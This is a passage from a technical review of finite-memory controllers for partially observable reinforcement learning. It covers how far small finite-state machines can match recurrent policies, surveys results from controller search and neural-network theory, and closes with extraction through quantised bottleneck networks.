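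*Approximate Information State for Approximate Planning and Reinforcement Learning* (Subramanian, Sinha and colleagues, 2022) studies a more flexible kind of summary, which, unlike a window, can keep an old cue and drop recent noise. By one of the paper's definitions, an information state is any function of the history that the agent can update step by step and that is enough to compute the expected reward and predict the next observation. The belief is one example. An agent can plan with an information state as if it were the state of the world, and if a summary meets the conditions only approximately, the resulting loss in performance is bounded.

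Even so, these conditions are stricter than good control requires. An agent has to count cells to predict its next observation in a corridor of known length, but the two-node controller does not need to count them.

### A stream of unreliable cues

The effect of limited memory is easy to calculate in a noisier version of the corridor. The agent passes 100 signs before it reaches the junction. Each sign points left or right and is correct with probability 0.7, independently of the others. The best policy is to turn the way most of the signs pointed. To do this, the agent can keep a counter that goes up by 1 for each "right" and down by 1 for each "left". At the junction, it turns right if the counter is positive, left if it is negative, and at random if it is zero.

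Now suppose the counter cannot go above c or below −c. At either limit, a sign that would push it further has no effect. This controller has 2c + 1 nodes. If the correct direction is right, the counter tries to move up with probability 0.7 and down with probability 0.3. In the long run, it must move from i to i + 1 as often as it moves back. Writing wᵢ for the share of time it spends at i, this means

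0.7 · wᵢ = 0.3 · wᵢ₊₁,

so each value is 7/3 times as likely as the one below it, and wᵢ is proportional to (7/3)ⁱ. A hundred signs are enough for the starting value to stop mattering.

With c = 1, the weights of −1, 0 and 1 are 3/7, 1 and 7/3, or 9, 21 and 49 after multiplying by 21. They add up to 79. The agent turns the wrong way whenever the counter is at −1 and half of the time when it is at 0, so the probability of error is (9 + 10.5)/79 = 24.7%. The other cases work the same way:

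| Limit c | Nodes | Weight of wrong turns | Total weight | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.929 | 3.762 | 24.7% |
| 2 | 5 | 1.112 | 9.390 | 11.8% |
| 3 | 7 | 1.191 | 22.172 | 5.4% |
| 5 | 11 | 1.239 | 121.027 | 1.0% |

Each additional pair of nodes cuts the error by more than half. Over 100 signs, a counter without limits can take 201 values, from −100 to 100, and has an error of about 0.002%. The last 190 nodes therefore improve the result by only one percentage point. Carr and colleagues similarly found that, in controllers they extracted from networks, adding nodes beyond a certain number raised the probability of meeting the specification only marginally.

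What the nodes store matters as much as how many there are. An agent that remembers the last three signs needs eight nodes, one for each combination, and has an error of 21.6%. Remembering the last five signs takes 32 nodes and still gives an error of 16.3%, far worse than the 11-node counter. Kutay, Eryilmaz and Shroff (2026) prove in *Finite-Memory Control of POMDPs* that a similar gap exists in a related problem, where the agent guesses a hidden bit from noisy readings and the bit occasionally changes. With 2ᴮ nodes, a controller that counts the readings is optimal and strictly better than one that remembers the last B readings.

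The clipped counter doesn't make the best use of its nodes either. If the three-node version moves from a limit back to zero only one time in five when it sees a contrary sign, its error falls from 24.7% to 17.8%, because it spends less time at zero, where the count favors neither answer.

### What searches for small controllers have found

Examples like these show that small controllers can be good, but not how often they are. Programs that search for controllers directly, without a neural network, provide some evidence on that. Andriushchenko and colleagues combine two such programs, PAYNT and Storm, so that each uses the other's results. PAYNT searches through controllers with one node, then two, and so on, and discards whole families when it can prove that none of their members beats the best controller so far. Storm explores the beliefs the agent can reach and turns the resulting policy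 into a controller with a node for each belief it explored.

The table compares the best controllers of each type that the combined method found on six problems. Size is the number of entries needed to write a controller down. A controller from the search needs two entries for each node it uses with each observation, so the average number of nodes per observation can be calculated from its size.

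| Problem | Measure | Search: value | Search: entries | Search: nodes per observation | Beliefs: value | Beliefs: entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query-s3 | reward | 509.49 | 26 | 2.2 | 511.32 | 7,700 |
| 4x5x2-95 | reward | 2.03 | 38 | 2.7 | 2.08 | 102 |
| Drone-4-2 | success probability | 0.94 | 1,500 | 1.0 | 0.97 | 140,000 |
| Hallway | cost (lower is better) | 15.46 | 86 | 1.9 | 12.55 | 1,800 |
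| Lanes+ | steps (lower is better) | 6,591 | 34 | 1.5 | 4,805 | 8,100 |
| Tiger-95 | reward | 31.61 | 48 | 3.4 | 50.38 | 58 |

On the first three problems, the small controller comes within about 3% of the larger one. In Drone-4-2 it uses no memory, and its success probability of 0.94 is close to the proven upper limit of 0.98. On the other three it does much worse. In Lanes+, for instance, it takes 37% more steps than the optimum of 4,805. Andriushchenko and colleagues built that problem to be hard for both programs.

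The search can do poorly even when a good small controller exists, as happened in Tiger-95. The belief-based controller there has only 58 entries, and each node takes up at least three of them, so it has fewer than 20 nodes.

The selection of problems makes it hard to generalise from these figures. Andriushchenko and colleagues left out benchmarks that either program could solve within seconds, and these probably include many with tiny optimal controllers. On the other hand, researchers designed most of the benchmarks by hand, and real tasks may need more memory. The best known value can also be far from the proven upper limit. On Refuel-20, the best known controller succeeds with probability 0.24 and the upper limit is 0.99, so the optimum could be anywhere in between.

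In *Learning Explainable and Better Performing Representations of POMDP Strategies*, Bork, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) instead start with a policy that Storm has already found and construct a small controller that reproduces it. This is closer to the case of a trained network, where the policy also comes first. More than half of their controllers have fewer than four nodes, and more than 80% have fewer than ten. In one case, 12 nodes replace 4,517 beliefs. These figures exclude the problems on which their program ran out of time, which may be the ones that need the most nodes.

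The most recent results also suggest that good control often needs little memory. Kutay and colleagues tested controllers with 4, 8 or 16 nodes on 11 standard problems and compared them with a planner with access to the full belief. On eight of the problems, their method came within 1% of the planner's reward. On two others, its reward was 6% and 10% lower, though on one of these a different method with the same number of nodes matched the planner.

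The exception was 4x5x2, where their 16-node controllers earned only 0.60, compared with 2.08 for the planner. Sixteen nodes are probably more than enough here too. In the comparison by Bork and colleagues, PAYNT found a four-node controller worth 2.02 on what appears to be the same problem. The search took about 47 minutes, so even this small controller was hard to find.

### When no small controller is good enough

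Some problems have no optimal finite controller. Suppose the junction in the sign example can come after any number of signs. An optimal agent then has to keep the full count. If "right" is ahead by 2 after one history and by 20 after another, ten more "left" signs should change the agent's decision in the first case but not in the second. The lead can be arbitrarily large, so no finite number of nodes can distinguish all such cases. The 11-node counter still comes within about one percentage point of the best policy.

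If the agent can also choose when to stop looking at signs, and can keep looking without penalty, no policy is optimal. An agent that turns as soon as one direction is ahead by c signs is wrong with probability 1/(1 + (7/3)ᶜ). For c = 5 this is 1.4%, and the controller needs nine nodes. A larger c always lowers the error, but never to zero.

In these examples, a small controller is at least close to the best achievable value. There is no general guarantee of this. Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved that no algorithm can decide, for every POMDP, whether some policy reaches the goal with a probability above a given threshold, such as one half. Their result also rules out any general formula for how many nodes are enough:

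- If some policy exceeds the threshold, it already does so within a finite number of steps. A finite controller that remembers everything during those steps exceeds it too.
- For a fixed number of nodes, an algorithm can check whether any controller of that size exceeds the threshold. *Constrained and Robust Policy Synthesis with Satisfiability-Modulo-Probabilistic-Model-Checking* (2025) notes that for deterministic controllers this problem is NP-complete, which means that it is solvable but probably takes exponential time in the worst case.
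- If one could calculate from the model how many nodes are enough, one could check every size up to that number and so decide the original question, which is impossible.

*Ensuring Logic in the Fog* (2026) notes that a controller's value depends heavily on how many nodes its designer allows, but that no algorithm can determine in general how many are necessary.

Even when a finite controller is sufficient, it may have to be very large. According to Carr and colleagues, controllers for temporal-logic goals can need a number of nodes exponential in the number of states. One reason is that an agent that must reach its target with certainty may have to remember the exact set of states it could be in. With 20 states, there are more than a million such sets.

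Kutay and colleagues calculate how much reward an agent loses in one such task when its controller has too few nodes. A token moves at random around a ring of K cells, and at each step the agent earns a point for naming the token's current cell. The agent knows the token's starting position. After that, it sometimes observes the exact position and sometimes only how far the token has just moved. An agent with enough memory can add up the movements and always name the right cell. When M is a power of two that divides K, the best controller with M nodes is right on only a fraction M/K of the steps where it observes just the movement. On a ring of 64 cells, a 16-node controller is right on at most 25% of those steps.

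The ring needs much more memory than the signs because every position requires a different action. The signs allow only two turns, and once one direction has a clear lead, the exact size of the lead rarely matters. The general lower bound of Kutay and colleagues depends on the same features. Too little memory greatly worsens performance when the agent often has to choose between many actions, the current observation does not show which one is right, and a wrong action does a lot of harm. The first premise is therefore plausible for tasks where past information affects only a few decisions, but false for tasks where the agent has to track a detailed quantity.

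### Why the network may still be doing something else

The existence of a small controller with nearly the same value is little evidence of how a particular network works. A network that has learned the task with the signs might keep the full count. If "right" leads by eight and six "left" signs follow, the network's count is +2 and it turns right. The 11-node counter stops at +5, falls to −1 and turns left. Such sequences are rare, so the two policies have nearly the same value, but a controller that reproduces the network's choices after every history needs far more than 11 nodes.

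Policies for the same task can also need different amounts of memory for reasons unrelated to precision. Bork and colleagues describe a robot that starts at a random place in a four-by-four grid, does not know its position, and has to reach a goal without falling into a hole. PAYNT's policy moves right once and then alternates between right and down, which takes three nodes. Storm's policy moves right three times and then always down, which takes at least five.

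The difference was much larger on a drone problem. Storm's policy covered 3,217 beliefs, and Bork and colleagues' program could not construct a controller for it within an hour. PAYNT found a single-node controller that succeeded with probability 0.87, compared with 0.75 for Storm's policy. Someone trying to copy Storm's policy would have had no sign that the task could be solved without memory.

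A recurrent network could be just as hard to copy. When two actions have the same effect, training doesn't favor either one, and the network's choice between them could depend in a complicated way on its whole history. An extraction method that imitates the network's actions must either reproduce these choices, which may take many nodes, or replace them with fixed probabilities. The size of the extracted controller therefore depends on what the network has learned to store as well as on what the task requires.

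## The argument from the network: how training can produce discrete memory

If a network's own memory is nearly discrete, a small controller can match its behaviour and not only its reward. Three things make such memory more likely, though the definition of a recurrent policy doesn't require it. Noise favours networks that keep their hidden state in well-separated regions. Networks with small weights forget old observations. Gradient descent can pull together the hidden states of histories that require the same behaviour. The theorems about noise and forgetting show that a finite number of memory nodes is enough, but their bounds are usually far too large to explain why three or four nodes often suffice. Only the work on gradient descent relates the number of nodes to the task.

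### Holding a fact in the presence of noise

Consider a network with a single hidden unit and the update h ← tanh(w·h + x), where x depends on the observation and tanh squashes any number into the range from −1 to 1. In the corridor task, let x be 3 for the cue "left", −3 for the cue "right" and 0 in every corridor cell. The weight w determines what happens to the cue:

- If w = 0.5, each corridor cell at least halves h, so h is below 0.001 after ten cells.
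- If w = 2, every positive h moves towards 0.957 and every negative h towards −0.957, and it stays there however long the corridor is.

With w = 2, the values 0.957 and −0.957 are attractors, which means that nearby hidden states move towards them, so the unit is a one-bit memory.

A unit that leaves h unchanged at every step could also preserve the cue, and it could store any number instead of one bit, but its errors would add up. If every step adds a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1, the total error after 100 cells has a standard deviation of 1, so a unit that started at 1 has the wrong sign about 16% of the time. The unit with w = 2 corrects errors as they occur. As long as no single error exceeds 0.26, a value of 0.44 or more never falls below 0.44, because tanh(2 × 0.44) − 0.26 is above 0.44.

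Casey (1996) proved in *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation, with Application to Recurrent Neural Networks* that a network performing a finite-state computation must organise its hidden states to mimic the states of the smallest machine for that computation. An online text, *DTRNN based on sigmoid units* (the initials stand for "discrete-time recurrent neural network"), lists conditions under which a network behaves as a given finite-state machine:

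- Each machine state has its own region of hidden states, and the regions do not overlap.
- The initial hidden state lies in the region of the machine's initial state.
- For each region and each observation, the update takes every point of the region into the same next region, the one that the machine's transition rule specifies.
- Every point of a region produces the output that the machine gives in that state.

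If a policy with deterministic actions meets these conditions, the regions are the nodes of an exactly equivalent controller. If the conditions hold only for hidden states and observations that occur in the environment, the controller is equivalent on reachable histories. But Casey's theorem assumes that the network performs a finite-state computation, so it cannot show that trained policies do.

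Noise may force a network to use discrete memory. Suppose noise can shift each of d hidden units by any amount up to η. After any history, the possible hidden states then fill at least a box with sides of length 2η. If two histories require different actions at some later point, and the network never makes a mistake, their boxes cannot overlap, because a hidden state in the overlap would have to lead to both actions. Before the noise, every unit is between −1 and 1, so all the boxes lie in a cube with sides of length 2 + 2η, which can hold at most (1 + 1/η)ᵈ non-overlapping boxes. For η = 0.1, the limit is 11 boxes for a network with one hidden unit and about 2 × 10³³ for a network with 32.

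The argument depends on the boxes having a minimum size, because a closed, bounded set can contain infinitely many separate regions. For example, the intervals from 1/3 to 1/2, 1/5 to 1/4, 1/7 to 1/6 and so on all fit between 0 and 1. Casey's original proof that noisy networks are limited to finite-state computation relied on the false claim that such a set can contain only finitely many. Maass and Orponen pointed out the error and gave a valid proof of a more general result in *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations*. Casey (1998) then repaired the original argument in *Correction to Proof That Recurrent Neural Networks Can Robustly Recognize Only Regular Languages*.

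The theorem of Maass and Orponen applies to networks that accept or reject strings. The hidden state must stay within a bounded set, and the noise must have a probability density that varies smoothly, except possibly at the borders between finitely many parts of that set. The network must also classify each string correctly with probability at least 1/2 + ρ, for some fixed ρ above zero. Under these conditions, a finite automaton can recognise the same strings, even if the network has arbitrary real-valued weights and unlimited computing time. The theorem can be applied to a policy by treating histories as strings and grouping them by which action is right. If the noisy network can reliably recognise the histories that call for each action, a finite controller can recognise them too.

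Maass and Orponen also proved a converse. For every finite automaton over a two-symbol alphabet, some recurrent network recognises the same language without error, provided the noise stays below some bound. Gaussian noise is unbounded, and according to Maass and Sontag's *A Precise Characterization of the Class of Languages Recognized by Neural Nets*, a network with Gaussian noise cannot even recognise the strings that begin with 0. At each step, with probability at least c, the noise moves the hidden state to a position that does not depend on the previous one. After r steps, a difference in the earlier input can therefore change the probability of any answer by at most (1 − c)ʳ. If c = 0.001, the network can no longer tell how the string began with 90% accuracy after 224 steps.

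The corridor cue is information of this kind, so no network with Gaussian noise can solve the corridor task reliably at every length. This may not matter much in practice. If c is one in a billion, the limit is about 223 million steps. In episodes much shorter than the limit, a controller that never forgets can have nearly the same value as the noisy network, although their action probabilities differ.

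Large weights have an effect similar to that of attractors. Merrill (2019), in *Sequential Neural Networks as Automata*, studies what happens as all of a network's weights are multiplied by an ever larger factor. Each tanh unit ends up at −1 or 1, which is called saturation, so a simple recurrent network with k units has at most 2ᵏ hidden states, and a GRU has at most 3ᵏ. For 32 units, these limits are about 4 billion and 2 × 10¹⁵. *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP* (2021) describes saturation as a simplifying assumption, meant to exclude representations that are impractical or impossible for a network to learn.

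Some evidence suggests that noise makes the assumption realistic. In *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages*, Oliva and Lago-Fernández (2020) added a small amount of noise to the units of their networks. The units tended to saturate to compensate, and the hidden states formed clusters that resembled the states of a finite-state machine. Without noise, training may not produce stable regions, as the drifting clusters of Zeng and colleagues showed. Most recurrent policies are trained without deliberate noise in the hidden state, though random variation in their observations may have some of the same effect.

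### Forgetting at a constant rate

A network can also have a finite equivalent because it forgets. An update is a contraction if, for some fixed r below 1, it multiplies the distance between any two hidden states that receive the same observation by at most r. In a simple tanh network, the update is a contraction if the largest singular value of the recurrent weight matrix is below 1, which means the matrix shortens every vector. *RNNs of RNNs* (2021) notes that many authors have proved this condition and derives several others for networks that run in continuous time. Some researchers design networks to be contracting because, as *Contracting Neural Networks* (2026) explains, contraction guarantees fast convergence and robustness to noise.

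Hammer and Tiño (2003), in *Recurrent Neural Networks with Small Weights Implement Definite Memory Machines*, proved that a network with this property can be approximated as closely as one likes, on inputs of any length, by a machine that remembers only a fixed number of recent inputs. The required number is easy to calculate. Let D be the largest possible distance between two hidden states. If two histories end with the same N observations, their hidden states are at most D·rᴺ apart. Now suppose that the policy has a decision margin of δ, meaning that no change of δ or less in a hidden state that it reaches can alter its action. A window of N observations then determines the action as soon as

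D·rᴺ ≤ δ.

With r = 0.5, D = 2 and δ = 0.05, five observations are not enough, because 2 × 0.5⁵ = 0.0625. Six are enough, because 2 × 0.5⁶ ≈ 0.031. If there are four possible observations, there are 4⁶ = 4,096 windows of length six, so a controller with one node per window reproduces the policy's actions. (It also needs some nodes for the first few steps, before the window is full.)

The bound grows quickly if the network forgets more slowly:

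| Shrinking factor r | Window N | Possible windows with 4 observations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 | 4,096 |
| 0.8 | 17 | 1.7 × 10¹⁰ |
| 0.9 | 36 | 4.7 × 10²¹ |
| 0.99 | 368 | about 10²²¹ |

The argument therefore proves that a finite controller exists, but it does not explain why a small one would. A controller can merge windows that lead to the same behaviour, but whether many windows do depends on the policy, not on the rate of forgetting.

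If the margin holds after every history, the window controller is exactly equivalent to the network. If it holds only after histories that can occur, the two are equivalent on those histories. Policies that choose actions at random usually have no margin, because any change in the hidden state changes the action probabilities slightly. For these policies, the argument shows instead that the controller closely matches the network. Suppose that moving the hidden state by a distance z changes the action distribution by at most z. With r = 0.5 and a window of 20, the probability that the two policies choose different actions is at most 2 × 0.5²⁰, or about two in a million, at each step. By the bound of Ross and colleagues, the loss over 600 steps is less than 0.7 out of a possible 600. But the controller may have 4²⁰ nodes, which is about a trillion.

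A contracting network cannot solve the corridor task if the corridor is long. With r = 0.5, the hidden states that follow "left" and "right" are at most 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ apart after 50 cells. The unit with w = 2 avoids this problem because it contracts only near its attractors. There it shrinks differences to about a sixth of their size at every step, which removes noise, but around zero it doubles them, which keeps the two cues apart.

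Forgetting also makes experiments harder to interpret, because it does not require training. Networks usually start with small weights, and Tiňo, Čerňanský and Beňušková found that the hidden states of such networks form clusters corresponding to recent inputs even before training. *Architectural Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2003) likewise notes that one can extract finite-memory machines from untrained networks. Clusters in a trained network are therefore weak evidence that it has learned discrete concepts, unless someone has compared it with the same network before training.

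### How gradient descent merges histories

van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, studied how discrete memory develops during training. Their main task was streaming parity: the network reads a sequence of zeros and ones and has to output whether the number of ones so far is even or odd. A machine with two states can do this for sequences of any length. The network had 100 hidden units and trained on all sequences of up to ten symbols, with no noise or regularisation and with small initial weights.

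After each pass through the data, van Rossem and Saxe extracted an automaton by treating hidden states as identical if they were very close together. The automaton had few states at first, because the small initial weights put all the hidden states near one another. It then grew into a complete tree with a separate state for every training sequence, as if the network were memorising the answers. When the training error reached zero, states began to merge, until every transition led to an existing state and the automaton was finite. At that point, the error on longer sequences suddenly fell for all lengths at once. The network was trained on sequences of ten symbols and was accurate on sequences of up to 10,000.

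Van Rossem and Saxe explain that hidden states merge because the network's output is a continuous function of its hidden state. Suppose two sequences require the same outputs whatever inputs follow, and the network already gives the right outputs after one of them. Moving the other sequence's hidden state towards the first's then brings its outputs closer to the right ones. Gradient descent therefore tends to pull the two hidden states together, although the training objective doesn't reward having few states.

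To make this precise, they model two nearby hidden states as vectors that training can move freely, and the outputs after each possible continuation as linear functions of those vectors. At the end of training, the squared distance between the two is

A/2 + √(A²/4 + B²).

B measures how much the required outputs differ. If they differ at all, B is positive, so the distance is too and the states stay apart. If they are the same, B is zero, and the distance is zero whenever A is negative. A is the initial squared distance minus a term that grows with the amount of training data and with how strongly the outputs respond to the hidden state. Van Rossem and Saxe estimate that A is negative if

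N · Gⁿ⁻ᵐ > C,

where N is the number of continuations in the training data, n is the length of the shortest one, m is the length of the shorter of the two sequences, and C is an unknown constant that depends on the network. G is the average factor by which the untrained update shrinks distances, so it is below 1 and gets smaller with smaller initial weights. If G is 0.5, each additional symbol in the shorter sequence doubles the left-hand side.

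The experiments agreed with the theory's main predictions:

- Only histories with the same future should merge. Of the 103,460 pairs that merged, all required the same outputs after every continuation.
- Short sequences should stay separate. Mergers occurred only above a minimum length.
- Merging should require enough data and small enough initial weights. As van Rossem and Saxe varied these, accuracy on sequences of 100 symbols jumped from 50%, which is chance, to 100%.

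The merging was also far from complete, because only about one in ten of the roughly one million same-parity pairs of sequences in the training set merged. The final automaton therefore had many more than two states until a standard minimisation algorithm reduced it to two. The Pong machines of Koul and colleagues also had many redundant states before minimisation.

This is the best available explanation of why the number of nodes can be small. Histories merge if they require the same future outputs, which is also when they share a node in the smallest exact controller. Once every transition leads to an existing state, the automaton matches the network on inputs of any length, so the mechanism can support exact equivalence, at least if hidden states within a small distance of each other are treated as identical.

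It is less clear how far the result carries over to control. Van Rossem and Saxe obtained similar results with tanh units and with tasks defined by random automata of up to seven states, but they built every task so that a small machine was the right answer. They also gave the network the correct output for every short sequence. In reinforcement learning, the network learns only from noisy rewards, and only on histories that its own policy produces. Nothing in training makes it treat other histories correctly, so one should expect equivalence on reachable histories at best. Van Rossem and Saxe also caution that an automaton may describe a network incompletely when the data are more complex or continuous.

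### Networks that compute more than a finite machine can

In the 1990s, Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved that a recurrent network can simulate a Turing machine, the standard model of a computer with unlimited memory. *Stronger Separation of Analog Neuron Hierarchy by Deterministic Context-Free Languages* (2021) explains that the result depends on the weights. Networks with integer weights and on-off units are equivalent to finite automata. Networks with rational weights and continuous units are equivalent to Turing machines, and those with arbitrary real weights can compute more than a Turing machine can.

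The extra power comes from storing an unlimited amount of information in the digits of a single number. *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2018) gives an example in which a unit's value, g, encodes a stack of symbols, and adding a zero to the stack changes g to g/4 + 1/4. Each addition shrinks the traces of all earlier symbols by a factor of four, so an ordinary 32-bit number has room for only about 15 zeros. The theorem of Maass and Orponen implies that any noise would wipe out the oldest symbols even sooner. Weiss and colleagues also think training is unlikely to find such a carefully arranged solution. Contracting networks cannot use this encoding, and *Reservoir Memory Machines as Neural Computers* (2020) shows that those with fixed recurrent weights lack the power of a Turing machine.

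Counting is a more practical challenge, because LSTMs learn to do it. An LSTM updates each of its memory cells by the rule

c ← f·c + i·g,

where f and i are gates between 0 and 1 and g is a new value between −1 and 1. If both gates are fully open and g is 1 or −1, the cell counts up or down by one, and no limit stops it from growing. A GRU instead takes a weighted average of the old value and a new one, so its units always stay between −1 and 1.

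Weiss and colleagues trained an LSTM and a GRU, with ten units each, to recognise strings of n a's followed by n b's, which is the same problem faced by the agent that has to walk back to its unmarked starting cell. The training strings had n up to 100. The LSTM remained correct up to n = 256, and its memory cells visibly acted as counters. The GRU made mistakes even within the training range, accepting strings with one b too many for n above 38. On a random test set, the LSTM was 100% accurate and the GRU 87%.

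A finite-state machine that matches this LSTM exactly, even only on strings with n up to 256, needs at least 256 nodes, one for each possible number of a's, so this trained network has no small finite equivalent. The LSTM also counts imperfectly because its gates do not open fully. It might add 0.99 for each a and subtract 0.98 for each b, and the error eventually adds up to a whole symbol.

Merrill's result is harder to reconcile with the idea that bounded networks have few states. He trained networks with only two hidden units to predict the next symbol in strings of n a's, n b's and a final c, with n between 5 and 1,000, and tested them with n between 2,000 and 2,200. If the units were saturated, a simple recurrent network would have at most four hidden states and a GRU at most nine. Both still solved the task almost perfectly, so they must have used small differences between unsaturated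 values. Merrill suggests that his GRU succeeded where that of Weiss and colleagues failed because predicting the next symbol is easier to learn from than a single label for the whole string.

The ability disappeared when he added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the hidden state:

| Network | Accuracy without noise | Accuracy with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent network | 100.0% | 49.9% |
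| GRU | 99.9% | 53.9% |
| LSTM | 99.9% | 99.9% |

The theory of noisy computation predicts this pattern. The theorem of Maass and Orponen requires hidden states to stay within a bounded set. The simple network and the GRU meet this condition, but an LSTM's memory cells can grow without limit, so neither noise nor saturation guarantees a finite controller for an LSTM policy unless episode length is limited.

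All of this concerns what networks can do when the task rewards exact counting. Hudák and colleagues also used LSTMs, which could presumably have learned to count, but three-node controllers matched the networks' value on several problems. A network that counts can still have a small equivalent of nearly equal value, as in the task with the unreliable signs.

### Beliefs in the hidden state

Some recurrent policies store much more than their actions require. In *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022) trained several types of recurrent network and estimated the mutual information between the hidden state and the belief. Mutual information measures, in bits, how much information one gives about the other.

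One of their tasks was a T-maze with a corridor of length 50, which has 102 possible situations (51 positions times two treasure locations). An optimal agent visits them equally often, so its belief contains log₂ 102 ≈ 6.7 bits of information. In the best networks, the hidden state captured about 6.5 of these bits. No network whose hidden state captured less than 5 bits achieved the maximum reward, although the two-node controller achieves it with one bit.

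The training method probably explains the difference. These networks learned to predict each action's Q-value, which is its discounted future reward, rather than learning actions directly. The treasure is worth 4 and the discount factor is 0.98, so the Q-value of the best action rises from about 1.5 at the start of the corridor to 4 at the junction. The network must track its position to predict this value. Histories that end in different cells therefore have different target outputs and should not merge, by van Rossem and Saxe's reasoning. A two-node controller can still choose the same actions as the network without reproducing its predictions. Lambrechts and colleagues expect similar results for networks that learn actions directly, but did not test this.

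In one experiment, they added variables that changed at random and had no effect on the reward. As training progressed, a GRU's hidden state contained less information about these variables and more about the relevant ones. With four irrelevant variables, however, it still contained more information about them than about the maze, because there was more to know about them.

Their other main task, Mountain Hike, is less favourable to small controllers. The agent moves across a landscape and observes only a noisy measurement of its altitude, so its belief is a distribution over continuous positions, and its position affects where it should go. In a harder version, where the agent also doesn't know which way it is facing, reward rose sharply as the mutual information increased from 2.5 to 4.5 bits. This suggests that detailed beliefs are useful in such tasks. It doesn't show how many nodes a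 good controller would need, because mutual information includes everything the hidden state reveals about the belief, whether or not it changes an action.

### Kolen's objection

Kolen argued in *Fool's Gold* that a finite machine extracted from a continuous network may be an artefact of how the observer divides up the hidden states. One of his two examples is a network with three hidden units and no input, which outputs A or B depending on the sign of the first unit. Kolen started it from a thousand hidden states within 0.01 of a common centre. After seven steps, some produced A and others B, and after fifty they had spread over the whole range of hidden states the network visits. If the initial cluster is treated as a memory node, it has no single next node, and dividing the space more finely only delays the problem.

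In the other example, a point moves around a circle at a constant speed, and an observer records at regular intervals whether it is on the left or on the right. Kolen shows that the set of all sequences that points with different speeds can produce is a context-free language that no finite automaton can recognise. If the observer divides the circle into three regions instead of two, the sequences form a language in a more complex class. The motion is the same in both cases, so the apparent complexity comes from the observer.

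This second example applies only partly to policies. The observer of the circle can choose any labels, but a policy's actions are part of the control problem. The number of nodes in the smallest exact controller depends on those actions, not on how the hidden states are divided. Some freedom remains when the observations are images, because someone must decide which images count as the same symbol.

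A network that spreads its hidden states apart is a more serious problem for methods that rely on clusters. If such a policy's actions depended on the details of its hidden state, it would have many equivalence classes, and a small controller would often disagree with it. Comparing the two on new histories can reveal the disagreement, but only if the histories are long enough. In Kolen's example, a controller that treated the initial cluster as one node would have predicted every output correctly for the first six steps.

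Kolen himself accepted that the objection may not matter if the network is used only to design a finite-state machine and is then thrown away. It still matters when the network stays in use and the extracted machine is supposed to explain how the network works.

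## Extracting a controller by discretising the hidden state

If a trained network's memory is nearly discrete, it should be possible to read the memory nodes off its hidden states. This requires a rule for which hidden states count as the same. Koul and colleagues train additional neural networks to group the hidden states, then insert these networks into the policy. The modified policy has finitely many memory states, and running it yields a table of transitions. Most cells of that table are usually blank, because the runs cover few of the possible combinations of memory state and observation. The small size of the machines that Koul and colleagues report depends heavily on how minimisation, the method's last step, treats these blanks.

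### Quantised bottleneck insertion

In the policies of Koul and colleagues, the first layers turn each observation into a vector of features f, the recurrent layer combines f with the old hidden state to produce the new one, h, and a final layer turns h into action probabilities. A finite-state machine needs finite sets of inputs and states, so the method discretises both f and h.

Extraction starts by running the trained policy and recording f and h at every step. For the Atari games, Koul and colleagues varied these runs by following the policy for a random number of steps in each episode, then replacing 30% of its choices with random actions. They found that this made the next stage more robust.

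In that stage, they train one quantised bottleneck network (QBN) on the features and another on the hidden states. A QBN is an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its own input. Its encoder E turns the input v into a code, and its decoder D turns the code back into a vector. Each of the B units in the code can take only the values −1, 0 and +1, so the output is

D(quantise(E(v))),

and training makes this as close to v as possible. The name "bottleneck" is slightly misleading, because the Atari experiments used 64 or 128 code units for a hidden state of only 32 numbers. The code is restrictive because each unit holds so little. Sixty-four three-valued units hold about 101 bits, compared with 1,024 bits for 32 ordinary 32-bit numbers.

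Before rounding, each code unit applies the function

φ(x) = 1.5 tanh(x) + 0.5 tanh(−3x).

Plain tanh also keeps the unit between −1 and 1, but it is steepest at zero, with a slope of 1. Small changes in x then easily push the unit away from zero, which makes the middle value hard to learn. In φ, the second term cancels the slope of the first at zero, since 1.5 − 0.5 × 3 = 0, so the output levels off near 0 as well as near −1 and 1. When outputs are rounded to the nearest of these three values, φ gives 0 for x between about −0.79 and 0.79, while tanh does so only between about −0.55 and 0.55.

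Rounding also interferes with training, because a small change in a unit's value usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero and the encoder learns nothing. Koul and colleagues solve this with a straight-through estimator, which rounds when it computes the output but treats the slope of the rounding step as 1 when it computes the gradient. Suppose a unit has the value 0.4, which rounds to 0, and a larger value would improve the reconstruction. The estimator passes this signal back to the encoder, and training then raises the value until it exceeds 0.5 and the code changes to 1. The estimated gradient is not the true one, so some steps may not help, but the method worked well in these experiments.

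The next step is to insert both QBNs into the policy. One goes between the features and the recurrent layer, and the other goes on the connection that carries the hidden state to the next time step. Let c be the code of the current hidden state, x the code of the new observation's features, and u the network's update function. If Dₕ and D_f are the two decoders and Eₕ is the hidden-state encoder, the next code is

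c′ = quantise(Eₕ(u(Dₕ(c), D_f(x)))).

Since c′ depends only on c and x, the modified policy is a finite-state machine. Koul and colleagues call it a Moore machine network because each code determines an action and neural networks still compute the transitions.

With perfect reconstruction, the modified policy would behave exactly like the original. In practice, reconstruction introduces errors, and the recurrent connection feeds them back into the memory at every step. A low reconstruction error does not guarantee good behaviour, because training penalises errors by their size, not by their effect on actions. If a network stored the corridor cue as a slight shift in one of its 32 units, a QBN could lose the cue with almost no increase in reconstruction error. The published code partly compensates for this. According to its documentation, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Moore Machine Networks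 (MMN)* (2018), the program inserts the hidden-state QBN into the policy after each pass through the data, tests the policy in the environment, and keeps the QBN that performs best.

If performance still drops, Koul and colleagues fine-tune the modified policy on the recorded runs so that its action probabilities match those of the original. In Breakout, this raised the modified policies' scores from between 25 and 85 to about 400.

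Carr and colleagues use a simpler version for POMDPs with a finite set of observations. They need a QBN only for the hidden state and place it directly before the layer that produces the action probabilities.

Finally, one runs the modified policy again and records the old memory code, the observation code, the new memory code and the action at each step. These records form a table with one row for each memory code that occurs and one column for each observation code. Each filled cell gives the next memory code. Minimisation then merges rows, followed by any columns that have become identical.

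### Why so few codes occur

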